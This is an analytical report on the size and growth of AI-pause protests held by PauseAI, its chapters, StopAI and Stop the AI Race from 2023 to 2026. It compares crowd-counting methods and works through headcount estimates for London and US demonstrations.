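# Turnout and Growth of AI Pause Protests, 2023 to 2025

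## The groups, and what each kind of number measures

Since the spring of 2023, a small protest movement has called on governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, temporarily or permanently. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the letter inspired PauseAI's name. PauseAI and a few related groups have since protested outside AI companies, government offices and international summits. How many people attend, and whether that number is growing, is hard to establish because each group keeps its own figures and the figures in circulation measure different things.

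### PauseAI, its branches and StopAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he worried that AI could end humanity. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. An older list of protests on PauseAI's website dates the Brussels protest to 23 May, but also has entries for Google DeepMind in London on 19 May and OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. PauseAI marked two other protests in the list "not officially PauseAI", but not these two, so which protest came first depends on which events the group counts as its own.

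The demand has stayed fairly stable. In May 2024, Gordon reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the protesters wanted governments to regulate AI companies and freeze work on new cutting-edge models until the companies accepted thorough safety testing. Two years later, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, described the public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. Both versions would allow development to resume once it is shown to be safe.

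PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Participants agree to a code of conduct that commits them to non-violence, obeying the law, and following police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Da Rui and Fournes treat protests as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency", meaning the voters whom politicians can see and count. A group that protests partly to show its size has an incentive to prefer large figures. That is a good reason to ask how the group got its figures, but not evidence that it inflates them.

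The organisation began as a server on Discord, a chat platform. Volunteers who met there started groups in their own countries, some of which became national chapters. PauseAI tells would-be founders to first describe their plans on the server and contact the global team, which gives them an email address for their country. Groups typically then set up a website and a legal entity, though most national groups are run by volunteers and have no paid staff. A "national group" can be anything from one or two people to a registered body with employees. Since a change of leadership in December 2025, Maxime Fournes has been chief executive of the global organisation and Meindertsma has chaired its board. The chapters form a federation and make most decisions themselves, but they share a charter and a code of conduct, and the global team can withdraw their right to use the PauseAI name.

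Joseph Miller leads PauseAI UK, one of these chapters. Its supporters incorporated it as a company on 28 December 2023, according to a PauseAI legal page.

Despite its name, PauseAI US has its own leadership and is not part of the PauseAI federation. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, was already running the American side of the movement in 2023, when she organised two protests, one against Meta's open release of its language models and one ahead of the British government's AI summit (The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* has her own account). She registered PauseAI US as a Californian non-profit in January 2024. Its aim is close to PauseAI's: in her profile for the Future of Life Institute, she describes advocacy for an international treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and further work can proceed safely. In 2026 the two groups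 fell out publicly. PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", objecting to attacks on people's character, and a volunteer posted the email under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. A worldwide total from PauseAI may or may not include the United States, so anyone adding an American number to it has to check first.

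Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched StopAI (also written Stop AI) in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics with PauseAI, in which both had been involved. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted civil disobedience that broke the law. A press release by Stop AI (2025) names a third co-founder, Derek Allen. The group works mainly in San Francisco. It says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

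Stop AI also wants more than PauseAI does. *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (Campbell, 2025) quotes Kirchner outside OpenAI's offices: "Our primary demand is to permanently ban Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence." Artificial General Intelligence means AI that outdoes any one person across all fields, and Artificial Superintelligence means AI that far outdoes all of humanity. In its written proposal, Stop AI goes further and asks governments to destroy existing general-purpose models, which it defines as any model at least as capable as GPT-4. The proposal rules out violence but accepts roadblocks and barricades at company entrances, methods that UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces to the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

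StopAI has two ideas about how many people it needs. One is to get 3.5% of the population into active peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on civil resistance against governments. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The other is that a small group could stop the technology "very easily" by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Turnout is crucial to the first idea but hardly matters to the second, so a headcount alone is a poor measure of what StopAI does, and its arrests and hunger strikes should be counted separately.

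### Which protests count

Many people have protested about AI without calling for a pause. The Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 were partly about studios' use of AI, and they put far more people on picket lines than any PauseAI event has drawn. If these strikes count as AI protests, the pause movement has never come close to holding the largest one. Animators protested against generative AI at the Annecy film festival in June 2025, and voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on voice cloning a month later. In Pittsburgh that July, students and others demonstrated against a summit on building data centres in Pennsylvania.

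The protests counted here are those whose main demand is to pause or stop the development of advanced AI. This leaves out the strikers and the animators, who wanted control over how employers use AI in their trades. It also leaves out some protests that targeted AI companies or their leaders mainly over other issues. For example, members of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, gathered outside the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2025, mainly to protest his support for a federal budget bill.

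It makes sense to judge a protest by the standing demand of the group that called it. A protest therefore counts if PauseAI, PauseAI US or StopAI organised it as part of a campaign to halt advanced AI, whatever its placards said about a particular company. Requiring each protest to call for a pause itself would exclude much of PauseAI's own record. Its June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind's London office made the narrower complaint that the company had broken its safety commitments, and Elmore's 2023 protest against Meta was about that company's release policy.

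Joint events are hard to classify. Da Rui and Fournes call a London march of February 2026 "the largest AI safety protest to date", where the word "safety" excludes the strikes from the comparison. PauseAI shared that march with groups concerned about AI's present-day harms, including Pull the Plug, so some of the marchers had presumably not come to support a pause. A single total for such an event belongs in the record only with a note on which other groups mobilized people.

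### Six terms and one invented protest

Suppose a group holds a protest outside an office one Saturday afternoon. Ninety people have registered on the event page. At half past two, the busiest moment, 40 people are on the pavement. Some leave early and others arrive late, so 55 take part over the afternoon. The group's chat server has 400 accounts. Protests were planned in six cities that day, and people turned up in five of them.

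| Term | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Peak headcount | The most people present at any one moment | 40 |
| Cumulative attendance | Everyone who took part at any time | 55 |
| Registration | Sign-ups on the event page | 90 |
| Site count | Cities or countries with a protest on a coordinated day | 6 planned, 5 held |
| Active volunteer | A person who gives time regularly, with the hours stated | 12, at five hours a month or more |
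| Local group | A city-level volunteer group within a national PauseAI organisation | 1 |

Every figure in the last column is true, and an organiser could put any of them in a press release. But switching from one kind of figure to another can make turnout seem to grow when it hasn't. If the group holds an identical protest six months later and reports 55 where it had reported 40, its turnout seems to have grown by 38%, or to have more than doubled if it reports registrations the second time. For movements this small, the apparent growth from such a switch can easily be larger than the real growth between two events.

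Cumulative attendance is never lower than the peak, and the gap widens with the length of the event. A vigil that runs for three days may have a peak of 10 and a cumulative attendance of 60. Registrations have no fixed relation to either number, because signing up is free, many registrants stay at home, and passers-by join without registering. Dividing the peak by the registrations gives a show-up rate, here 44%, which is useful for rough conversion only where someone has measured it at comparable events. The event platform Luma labels registrants "Went" after the event whether or not anyone checked that they came, so a page that marks 90 people as "Went" shows only that 90 people registered.

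A site count measures how widely a protest spread, not how many people attended. PauseAI tells organisers in its protest guide that even a protest "with only one participant" can have a big impact, so a count of five cities could mean five protesters or five hundred. It also matters whether the count comes from an announcement or from evidence that people gathered, because planned protests can fall through, for example when a volunteer falls ill.

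The 400 accounts on the chat server fit none of the six terms. An account shows only that somebody once clicked a link. The man police arrested after an attack on Altman's home in April 2026 had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that he had never been a member. That is fair by the usual meaning of the word, but the other accounts on the server don't make their holders members either, so a server total should not be used as a membership count.

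"Active volunteer" is a better measure if the required hours are stated. Someone who gives an afternoon a year and someone who organises full-time are both volunteers, and raising the threshold from one hour a month to five can shrink a total severalfold. Older figures deserve particular caution. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI had no way to track actual participation until it deployed Activoice, a tool for emailing politicians, after the leadership change of December 2025.

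Local groups are easy to count, but the number ever launched will exceed the number still meeting because groups are hard to keep going. In Germany, by the same account, when someone in a city offers to lead a group, a full-time volunteer travels there to help with flyers and a first event, and the new group then joins a monthly call. Elsewhere, some groups ended because one or two people got busy or moved away.

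### Counting forty people, and counting a march

One person can count a standing crowd of 40 without statistics by photographing it from a step or a window at the busiest moment and counting heads, preferably twice. Computers can also do the count. Jefferson Public Radio (2017) reported that they easily tell apart a few people who are not packed together and have difficulty only with big, dense crowds. A photograph taken before or after the peak gives too low a number, so the highest count from several photographs is a minimum for the peak.

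Guessing from inside the crowd is much worse. Even a small crowd feels large to the people standing in it, so they tend to guess too high, as the New Statesman explained in *How can you tell how big a protest march is?* (2019). At a small protest, deciding who counts as a protester can also affect the total more than any counting error. Four reporters, a police officer and a few passers-by would add nearly a fifth to a crowd of 40, but would make almost no difference to a crowd of 40,000.

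A march is harder to count because no one ever sees all of it. People hide one another, the column stretches and bunches, and some people join or leave on the way. Organisers of larger marches use one of two methods, which Women's March SD's *Crowd Size Estimation Guidance* explains for its volunteers. The area method multiplies the space a crowd fills by its density. The flow method counts people as they pass a fixed point, usually on film. The flow method is feasible for a march of a few hundred, but it counts only the people who pass that point, so the result is neither a peak nor a cumulative figure. Suppose the 55 people in the example marched instead of standing still. If 12 went home before the column reached the camera and 6 joined after it, the film would show 37. The guidance therefore also calls for footage of the crowd at its peak, and for organisers to state their method and,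 where needed, a range when they publish a figure.

Often the only surviving evidence of a protest's size is a phrase in a news report. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of the University of Connecticut and Harvard that has logged American protests since 2017, has a fixed procedure for such cases, described in the Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024). Its researchers convert a vague word to the lowest number it allows, so "hundreds" becomes 200, and then take the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates on record. They exclude a source's claims about its own crowds if it regularly exaggerates. By the same logic, "dozens" would become 24. If a reporter wrote "dozens" about the invented protest and the organiser claimed 55, the procedure would yield 39.5, almost exactly the true peak. That would be luck, because "dozens" is vague and the organiser's figure is a cumulative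 total, and a midpoint is reliable only when the estimates measure the same thing.

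## Headcounts at PauseAI's London protests

London has the longest series of pause protests in one city under largely the same organiser. Joseph Miller was at the first in May 2023, and PauseAI UK, the chapter he directs, organised or co-organised the largest ones of 2025 and 2026. Comparing London's protests over time avoids some of the problems of comparing cities, where organisers differ in how hard they work and how they count. Miller says that London has consistently hosted larger AI protests than any other city, so if turnout has grown anywhere, the growth should be visible there.

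In 2026 PauseAI UK published a chart of attendance at its protests. Miller describes the figures as rough and says they tend to reflect the most people present at any one time. Most other people who gave a figure for a London protest did not explain how they got it.

### From two people to about twenty

The first protest is the easiest to count. Alistair Stewart organised it outside Google DeepMind's office in King's Cross, and Miller joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The Islington Tribune, a local newspaper, covered the protest in 2023, so the number doesn't depend on his memory alone. Two years later, Loubser named the same two men in the same paper, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

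Hecklers also confronted Sam Altman that month when he spoke at University College London. The table below lists the date but no headcount, because hecklers are hard to tell apart from the rest of the audience.

PauseAI supporters then protested in Parliament Square in June 2023 and again on 21 October. The October protest was part of an international day of action, which the advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported in its newsletter without attendance figures. The best guide to the size of both protests is Miller's statement that PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people before he began to spend most of his time on the group, in about spring 2025. If he was including the 2023 protests, which took place before the chapter became a company, every protest in the series until then drew fewer than 50 people.

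On 1 November 2023, the protesters went to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north-west of London where the British government was hosting its first AI summit. A commenter who read PauseAI UK's chart put attendance at around 20 both there and at the next protest, in May 2024. The Bletchley Park figure is the organiser's, reported second-hand.

The May 2024 count is much more reliable. On Monday 13 May, protesters stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in central London. Gordon, who photographed them and interviewed several, put the group at "20 or so". WIRED's report, quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, also gives the number as "20 or so". Its reporter was evidently close enough to hear somebody suggest "Later?" when the group, mostly young men, got stuck on a chant after "When do we want it?"

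Both reporters may have used the same phrase because they asked the same organiser, but each could see the whole group on a side street and would have noticed if the number was badly wrong. "20 or so" could mean anything from about 17 to 25, which is precise enough to compare with a later crowd of 60, but not with one of 24.

The February 2025 protest was smaller than either of the two before it. Miller calls it a genuine anomaly, because he was busy at the time and put far less work into organising it than usual. He says attendance always correlates strongly with that work. This is a fair reason not to read the dip as a loss of public interest. If he is right, though, some of the growth after he went nearly full-time in 2025 presumably came from the extra organising.

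London turnout seems to have stayed flat or fallen in the fifteen months from Bletchley Park to February 2025. However, "fewer than 50" would be an odd way to describe a record of 20, so one of the two Parliament Square protests, which have no counts, may have drawn 30 or 40 people. In that case, London had a larger protest in 2023 than in 2024, and the later rise would start from a higher base than the 20 people outside the science ministry.

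### Google DeepMind, 30 June 2025

On Monday 30 June 2025, PauseAI members staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its offices in King's Cross. PauseAI described the protest as its biggest yet, which is probably true, but reported turnout ranges from "a few dozen" to more than 100.

The figure of 100 is a forecast, so it doesn't show how many people came. Three days before the protest, Foot reported in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that the group expected more than 100 people at around half past five on the Monday. According to the commenter on PauseAI UK's chart, more than 100 people had signed up, so the forecast may well have come from the sign-up page.

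Three other descriptions date from after the event:

- A log of AI protests, compiled about two weeks later, puts attendance at about 60. It doesn't explain where the number came from.
- The commenter put it at "closer to 75", with a question mark.
- Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the march of February 2026, mentions a PauseAI protest the previous summer that attracted "just a few dozen people". It gives no date, but in the same article Miller recalls a "tiny protest eight months ago", which fits June.

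These figures can mostly be reconciled. Sixty people are five dozen, so a reporter looking back from a much larger march could reasonably call them a few dozen. The gap between 60 and 75 would make sense if 60 was the peak and 75 included people who left early or came late. But 75 seems to come from PauseAI UK's chart, which is supposed to show peaks. If 75 was the peak, the log is too low, perhaps because someone estimated the crowd before everybody had arrived from work. Miller's reply gives 75 a little support. He told the commenter that his points were basically valid and corrected him on other protests, but not on this number.

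The commenter later listed the numbers of people who had come specifically to call for a pause as 20, 20, 40 and 150. The 40 appears to be for June 2025, and he didn't explain why it was lower than his earlier figure of 75. A crowd of 40 would still be "a few dozen", but it might not have been PauseAI UK's biggest protest, since we know only that the old record was below 50.

The two sources that might have established how many people attended don't give a headcount. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls the event the biggest protest yet. Loubser, who covered it for the local paper, wrote that "hundreds more" had joined the campaign's calls since 2023, which describes the campaign's supporters rather than the people at the protest.

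Turnout therefore seems most likely to have been 60 to 75, with 40 as an outside possibility. The likely range is at least triple the 20 or so people who attended in May 2024, thirteen and a half months earlier.

However, many of these people may not have been Londoners. PauseAI had held its first international conference, PauseCon, in Shoreditch over the preceding weekend. On the event page, *PauseCon London 2025*, PauseAI UK offered accommodation for up to 50 attendees and announced that the organisers would use the gathering to hold "our biggest ever protest". Miller says that about 60 volunteers from around the world came to the conference. Loubser interviewed one protester, Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia.

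Nobody seems to have recorded how many of the 60 stayed until Monday evening. If half of them did, they made up 30 of the 60 to 75 protesters, and the remaining 30 to 45 would be roughly double the turnout of May 2024. If nearly all of them stayed, the rest of the crowd was no larger than the group outside the science ministry. The protest was bigger in either case, but it is weak evidence that PauseAI's following in London had tripled. (It is also a little suspicious that the log's figure for the protest is the same as Miller's for the conference. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have mixed up the two events.)

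PauseAI UK has been open about building crowds this way. Miller says it is generally much easier to get people to sign up for a conference or talk first, and that organisers can then direct them to a protest around the same time.

### King's Cross, 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK held the next large protest, a Saturday march, jointly with other groups. The march set off from OpenAI's London office on Pentonville Road, passed the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, and ended with an assembly in a church hall in Bloomsbury.

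On the day, PauseAI (2026) said in a press release that "more than 300 people" had marched. Transformer, whose reporter walked with them, gives an estimate of 300 at the peak but doesn't say who made it. Two Turkish outlets that mentioned the march that November also wrote "more than 300" and described the route in nearly the same words as the press release. All of these figures could come from a single estimate by the organisers, so repetition alone doesn't show that the number is reliable.

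Miller has since been more cautious than the press release. He calls the number "highly uncertain" because this was the first of the protests where it was basically impossible to see everyone at once. At the earlier ones, one person with a camera could in principle have counted everyone.

Evans (2026), in the Spectator column *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, gives a clearly separate and much lower figure, describing "a group of 100 activists" at the warm-up rally on Pentonville Road. He wasn't sympathetic to the march, and he was describing its start, before latecomers had joined. Even so, for both his figure and the figure of 300 to be right, the crowd must have tripled between the rally and the peak. That can happen if many people arrive late, but Evans's number is a reason to suspect that 300 is somewhat high.

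Pull the Plug, the main partner, claimed 500 attendees. Miller cites this as a rival estimate of turnout to show that PauseAI UK's figure of 300 was "reasonably conservative". But according to Transformer, the 500 covered the entire day, including the assembly. If so, the two figures measure different things and could both be true.

The assembly can't account for much of the difference. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports that "dozens of people" took part in it, and many of them had presumably come straight from the march. Even if 99 people were in the hall and none had marched, the total would be only about 400. For the figure of 500 to be right, at least 100 more people must have joined the march at some point without being there at its busiest moment. That is possible on a route with several stops and speeches, but nobody counted them, so 500 is best treated as a claimed upper limit.

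In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer writes that she marched with "thousands of other people". Her figure can be set aside because both organisers claimed far fewer, even though they had an interest in a large figure. Including it in an average would badly distort the result. If "thousands" is read as 2,000, averaging it with Evans's 100 gives 1,050, more than twice what even Pull the Plug claimed for the whole day.

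### How many marched for a pause

Pull the Plug was a few months old at the time. According to Transformer, Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise also took part.

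The march's official demand was PauseAI's. The sign-up page, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, called on the head of every AI company to state publicly that they would support a pause if all the others paused too. The march therefore belongs in the series under the rule that a protest is judged by its organisers' standing demand. But many marchers had come for other reasons. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors and illustrators who feared that AI was copying their work and replacing them, and often heard about data centres and their water use. A musician wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. One speaker talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

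Miller wrote after the march that the two main groups had been "represented in equal numbers". The commenter therefore halved 300 to estimate that 150 people were there for a pause. Miller replied that this was a bit too low, since PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both. He also conceded that 300 might overstate the trend because the protest was joint.

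People who came for both groups seem to belong in PauseAI's share, so 150 is closer to a minimum than a midpoint if the peak was 300. If Evans is closer to the truth and the peak was 200, an equal split would give PauseAI 100.

The apparent growth depends heavily on which marchers are counted. Compared with the 60 to 75 people who turned out in June 2025, turnout was four to five times as large if everyone on the march counts, but only 2 to 2.5 times as large if 150 of the marchers are attributed to PauseAI. The smaller multiple is the better measure of PauseAI's own support, while the larger one better reflects how many people a coalition could bring onto the street behind a demand for a pause.

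It is also unclear where Pull the Plug's half of the marchers came from. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that the group had about 300 members by October 2026. It probably had fewer in February, within weeks of its public launch, so some of the marchers must have come through other networks. The organisers said they had the support of Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres across Britain that weekend.

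In the press release about the march, Miller said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." That was true of the two most recent London protests but not, as he later acknowledged, of the one in February 2025.

### London protests since the march

After the march, PauseAI UK aimed to hold an ambitious conference or speaker event in London within six months, and a protest around the same time at least twice as large as February's. If 300 people marched in February, the target was at least 600 by about early autumn 2026.

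The next recorded protest took place outside Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and people were signing up to PauseAI in unusual numbers. Foot and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) both reported on the protest. Foot's article is about a surge in support, so he would probably have mentioned a record crowd. He gives no headcount, which is weak evidence that fewer than 600 people attended. The protest was also on a working day, and the organisers would have had little time to prepare if they were responding to the resignation.

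A few weeks later, hundreds of people rallied outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for armies and police forces. Formosa Deportiva mentions the rally in its article on Pull the Plug but doesn't name PauseAI as an organiser, so the rally doesn't belong in this series.

PauseAI UK's next march, on Saturday 21 November 2026, went from the BBC's offices in central London to Downing Street. Both News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put attendance at "hundreds". These are the two Turkish outlets that repeated February's figure. Their articles share so much wording that they should count as one source, probably the Turkish news agency Anadolu, whose interviews Yeni Şafak uses.

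*«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, an article in the Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня, cites a correspondent of the state news agency TASS for a higher figure of about 1,000 people at Downing Street, most of them young. The article appears to be about the same protest.

"Hundreds" and "about 1,000" are compatible only if the crowd was near the top of what "hundreds" can mean. There is some reason to doubt this, because the Turkish reports compare the march with February's "more than 300" without calling it larger, and a reporter who had just seen a crowd three times that size would probably have mentioned it. But the TASS correspondent is the only person on record as trying to give a number. Under the Crowd Counting Consortium's rule, "hundreds" becomes 200, and the midpoint with 1,000 is 600, which is exactly PauseAI UK's target, but the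 two figures are too far apart for the match to mean much. PauseAI UK may have reached its target size, but if so, it did so late, almost nine months after the February march.

The Turkish reports name PauseAI UK as the only organiser, so the fair comparison is with its share of the February march, which was 150 people. Even the low reading of 200 would be a third more than that, and 1,000 would be nearly seven times as many.

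Pull the Plug announced its own march for Saturday 5 December, starting from the BBC's Portland Place building. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asks for regulation and democratic oversight of AI, does not mention a pause, and invites people to join climate, anti-racist, trade union or student blocs. The February partners' separate marches, two weeks apart in the same part of London, could show how many people each group can mobilise without the other, but only if someone counts both in the same way.

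### The series in one table

| Date | Place | Count | Type of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, King's Cross | 2 | Everyone present, both named | Loubser; Miller in Foot |
| May 2023 | Altman's talk, University College London | – | Hecklers, no count | – |
| June 2023 | Parliament Square | Under 50 | Organiser's ceiling | Miller |
| 21 October 2023 | Parliament Square | Under 50 | Organiser's ceiling | Miller |
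| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | About 20 | Organiser's peak, as a commenter read it | PauseAI UK's chart |
| 13 May 2024 | Science ministry | "20 or so" | Reporters at the scene | Gordon; WIRED, in Slashdot |
| February 2025 | London | Probably under 20 | Organiser's peak, as a commenter read it | PauseAI UK's chart |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, King's Cross | 60 to 75 | Two rough estimates | Protest log; commenter |
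| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross march | About 300, of whom perhaps 150 for PauseAI | Organisers' peak | PauseAI; Transformer; Miller |
| 28 February 2026 | The same march and the assembly | 500 | Organiser's cumulative figure | Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
| 15 September 2026 | Downing Street | – | Reported without a count | Foot |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 | Press estimates | A News; Yeni Şafak; Подмосковье сегодня |

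The counts get less precise as the crowds get larger. The 2024 counts were uncertain by only a few people either way, whereas the highest estimate for November 2026 is five times the smallest number that "hundreds" could mean. A single careful count would therefore most improve the most recent figures, which matter most for judging whether growth has continued.

The protests at Bletchley Park, the science ministry and Google DeepMind in 2025 were all on working days, while the two large marches of 2026 were on Saturdays, when more people are free. The day of the week can't fully explain the higher turnout, because fewer than 50 people came on Saturday 21 October 2023. But it probably exaggerates the growth from June 2025 to February 2026, in addition to the effect of sharing the February march with Pull the Plug.

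## Headcounts at protests in San Francisco and other US cities

American turnout is much harder to follow than London's. Activists protested for a pause in San Francisco, Boston and New York between May 2023 and the end of 2025, but only one of those protests has a headcount from someone who was there. The organisers also changed. Elmore ran the San Francisco protests of autumn 2023 before she registered PauseAI US, and a separate group, Stop the AI Race, called the largest marches of 2026. The counts below leave out StopAI's own actions at OpenAI.

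### One count in two and a half years

| Date | Place | Count | Type of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2023 | OpenAI, San Francisco | No count found | – |
| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | No count found | – |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco | 30 to 40 | Participant's estimate |
| 21 October 2023 | Boston | No count found | – |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | No count found | – |
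| May 2024 | US sites of the international protest | No count found | – |
| 9 to 11 February 2025 | New York, three days | No count found | – |
| Rest of 2025 | Any PauseAI US protest | No count found | – |

The only headcount is from San Francisco, on the international day of action when PauseAI supporters also protested in London's Parliament Square. A participant later wrote that about 30 to 40 people came to the two-hour San Francisco protest. He was estimating, but the crowd was small and the protest short, so his estimate can serve as a rough figure for peak attendance. The London protest drew fewer than 50 people, so the two may well have been the same size.

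Elmore said this protest and the one outside Meta three weeks earlier cost around $2,000 each, not counting her salary. The similar costs suggest she planned them on a similar scale, but they don't show how many people came to the Meta protest.

There is only an anecdote about the February 2024 protest outside OpenAI. Someone later recalled that the most talented speaker at a PauseAI protest there in "March 2024" was a woman who condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians. This was probably the February protest, misdated by a few weeks. If so, people with other causes were already coming to PauseAI's American protests two years before the London march with Pull the Plug.

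In New York, volunteers planned protests on three consecutive days around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* and its page for the Tuesday give the same Manhattan address and ask people to register, but neither shows how many people registered or attended. Even with daily headcounts, the busiest day would be the right figure to compare with other protests, because adding all three would count people who came every day three times.

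### What later records imply

PauseAI US promised in its invitation, *PauseCon US*, to end an April 2026 conference in Washington with "our largest demonstration ever." Close to 100 people reportedly came to the demonstration. If it was the group's largest, no earlier PauseAI US protest had drawn as many as 100 people, which puts a rough ceiling on the missing headcounts.

Michaël Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, made a broader claim, calling his March 2026 march the biggest AI safety protest in US history and putting attendance at nearly 200. If he is right, no protest in the table drew more than 200 people, including those held before PauseAI US existed. Both organisers had an interest in announcing a record, but the American scene is small, and they would probably have known about a much larger earlier protest.

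The US record to the end of 2025 consists of one estimate of 30 to 40 people and a probable upper limit of about 100. This isn't enough to show whether turnout grew, fell or stayed flat, since it could have doubled to 70 or 80 by 2025 or dropped to ten and still fit these figures. London, by comparison, has usable counts for at least four dates in the same period.

### The march of 21 March 2026

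Trazzi is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. His group's single demand, quoted from its website in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), is that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if every other major lab credibly does the same. PauseAI UK had made nearly the same demand in London three weeks earlier.

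The march went from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then to those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. There are three figures for its size:

- Trazzi wrote the next day that "nearly 200 people" had marched.
- One of the speakers, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, describes relaxing in a park afterwards with "another fifty or so people" from the march, which he had completed "along with another hundred or so others". The wording is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that about 150 people marched and a third of them went on to the park.
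- Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported for local television that "dozens of protesters" had gathered outside Anthropic.

Turnout was probably 150 to 200. Campbell's figure is for the first stop, so latecomers could explain the gap, as with the London march, but so could an organiser's optimism. The speaker's figure is useful because he was sympathetic and agreed with Trazzi that the march was a record, but still gave a lower number.

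That is about four to six times the crowd of October 2023. The speaker said that most of these people hadn't come to earlier protests such as PauseAI's, so the increase shouldn't be read as PauseAI's growth. He described them as mostly the "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" type of crowd, after the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He wasn't sure why they came this time but guessed that timing and branding had both helped.

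### Friends of friends

The same speaker gives the clearest account of how marchers heard about the event. Volunteers had put a lot of work into handing out flyers and promoting it, but it seemed to him that virtually everyone was there because "they had a personal connection to someone else who was ...". He compares it to getting people to see your band at the local bar, where posters bring in few strangers and the audience is the friends, and friends of friends, you can persuade to come.

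This is one man's impression. A speaker at a march mostly talks to people who know him or know of him, so he would tend to overestimate how well connected the crowd was. One reader replied that they had come partly because he was listed as a speaker, which is a weaker tie than friendship.

One participant in the October 2023 protest estimated the crowd at 30 to 40 and said he knew about 80% of them. He knew them from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment circles, overlapping communities that had worried about AI long before the protests began. The organisers had advertised the protest on an online forum that those circles read, and suggested that readers who lived elsewhere tell friends and family near a protest. The participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past, and that perhaps a quarter of the groups on foot took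 a leaflet. But he didn't think the campaign had so far sparked an independent protest movement.

If both men are right, the larger crowd of 2026 drew much the same kind of people as the smaller one of 2023. Many Bay Area residents already believed that AI might kill everyone, but most of them stayed home until a new organiser, with a new name and demand, got them out. A crowd recruited this way can grow very quickly, but its growth can also stop quickly once everyone in the network who is willing to march has done so. The speaker hoped to reach friends of friends of friends, and eventually the millions of Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast but know nobody at the march.

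The wording of the demand also affects who comes. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he joined the group's next march, in July, because he admired the precision of its conditional demand, and that he wouldn't have joined a march about AI being bad in general. In 2023, a reader of the San Francisco announcement hesitated to share it with regular protesters because he expected them to find a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 a ridiculously small demand and to criticise him for endorsing it. A narrow demand may therefore attract people who don't usually protest and put off some of those who do.

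### The Capitol, 13 April 2026

PauseAI US held its rally in front of the Capitol on a Monday. De Simone, who spoke there, puts attendance at "close to 100 participants" in *A future worth fighting for*, which reproduces his speech. He doesn't say who counted. He presumably had a good view of the crowd, but he also had an interest in the event's success.

The rally was part of PauseCon, a four-day conference that brought dozens of volunteers from 18 states to lobby members of Congress. An attendee's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), lists the protest on the main programme, along with a lobbying workshop and meetings with congressional offices. PauseAI UK had gathered its June 2025 crowd in the same way.

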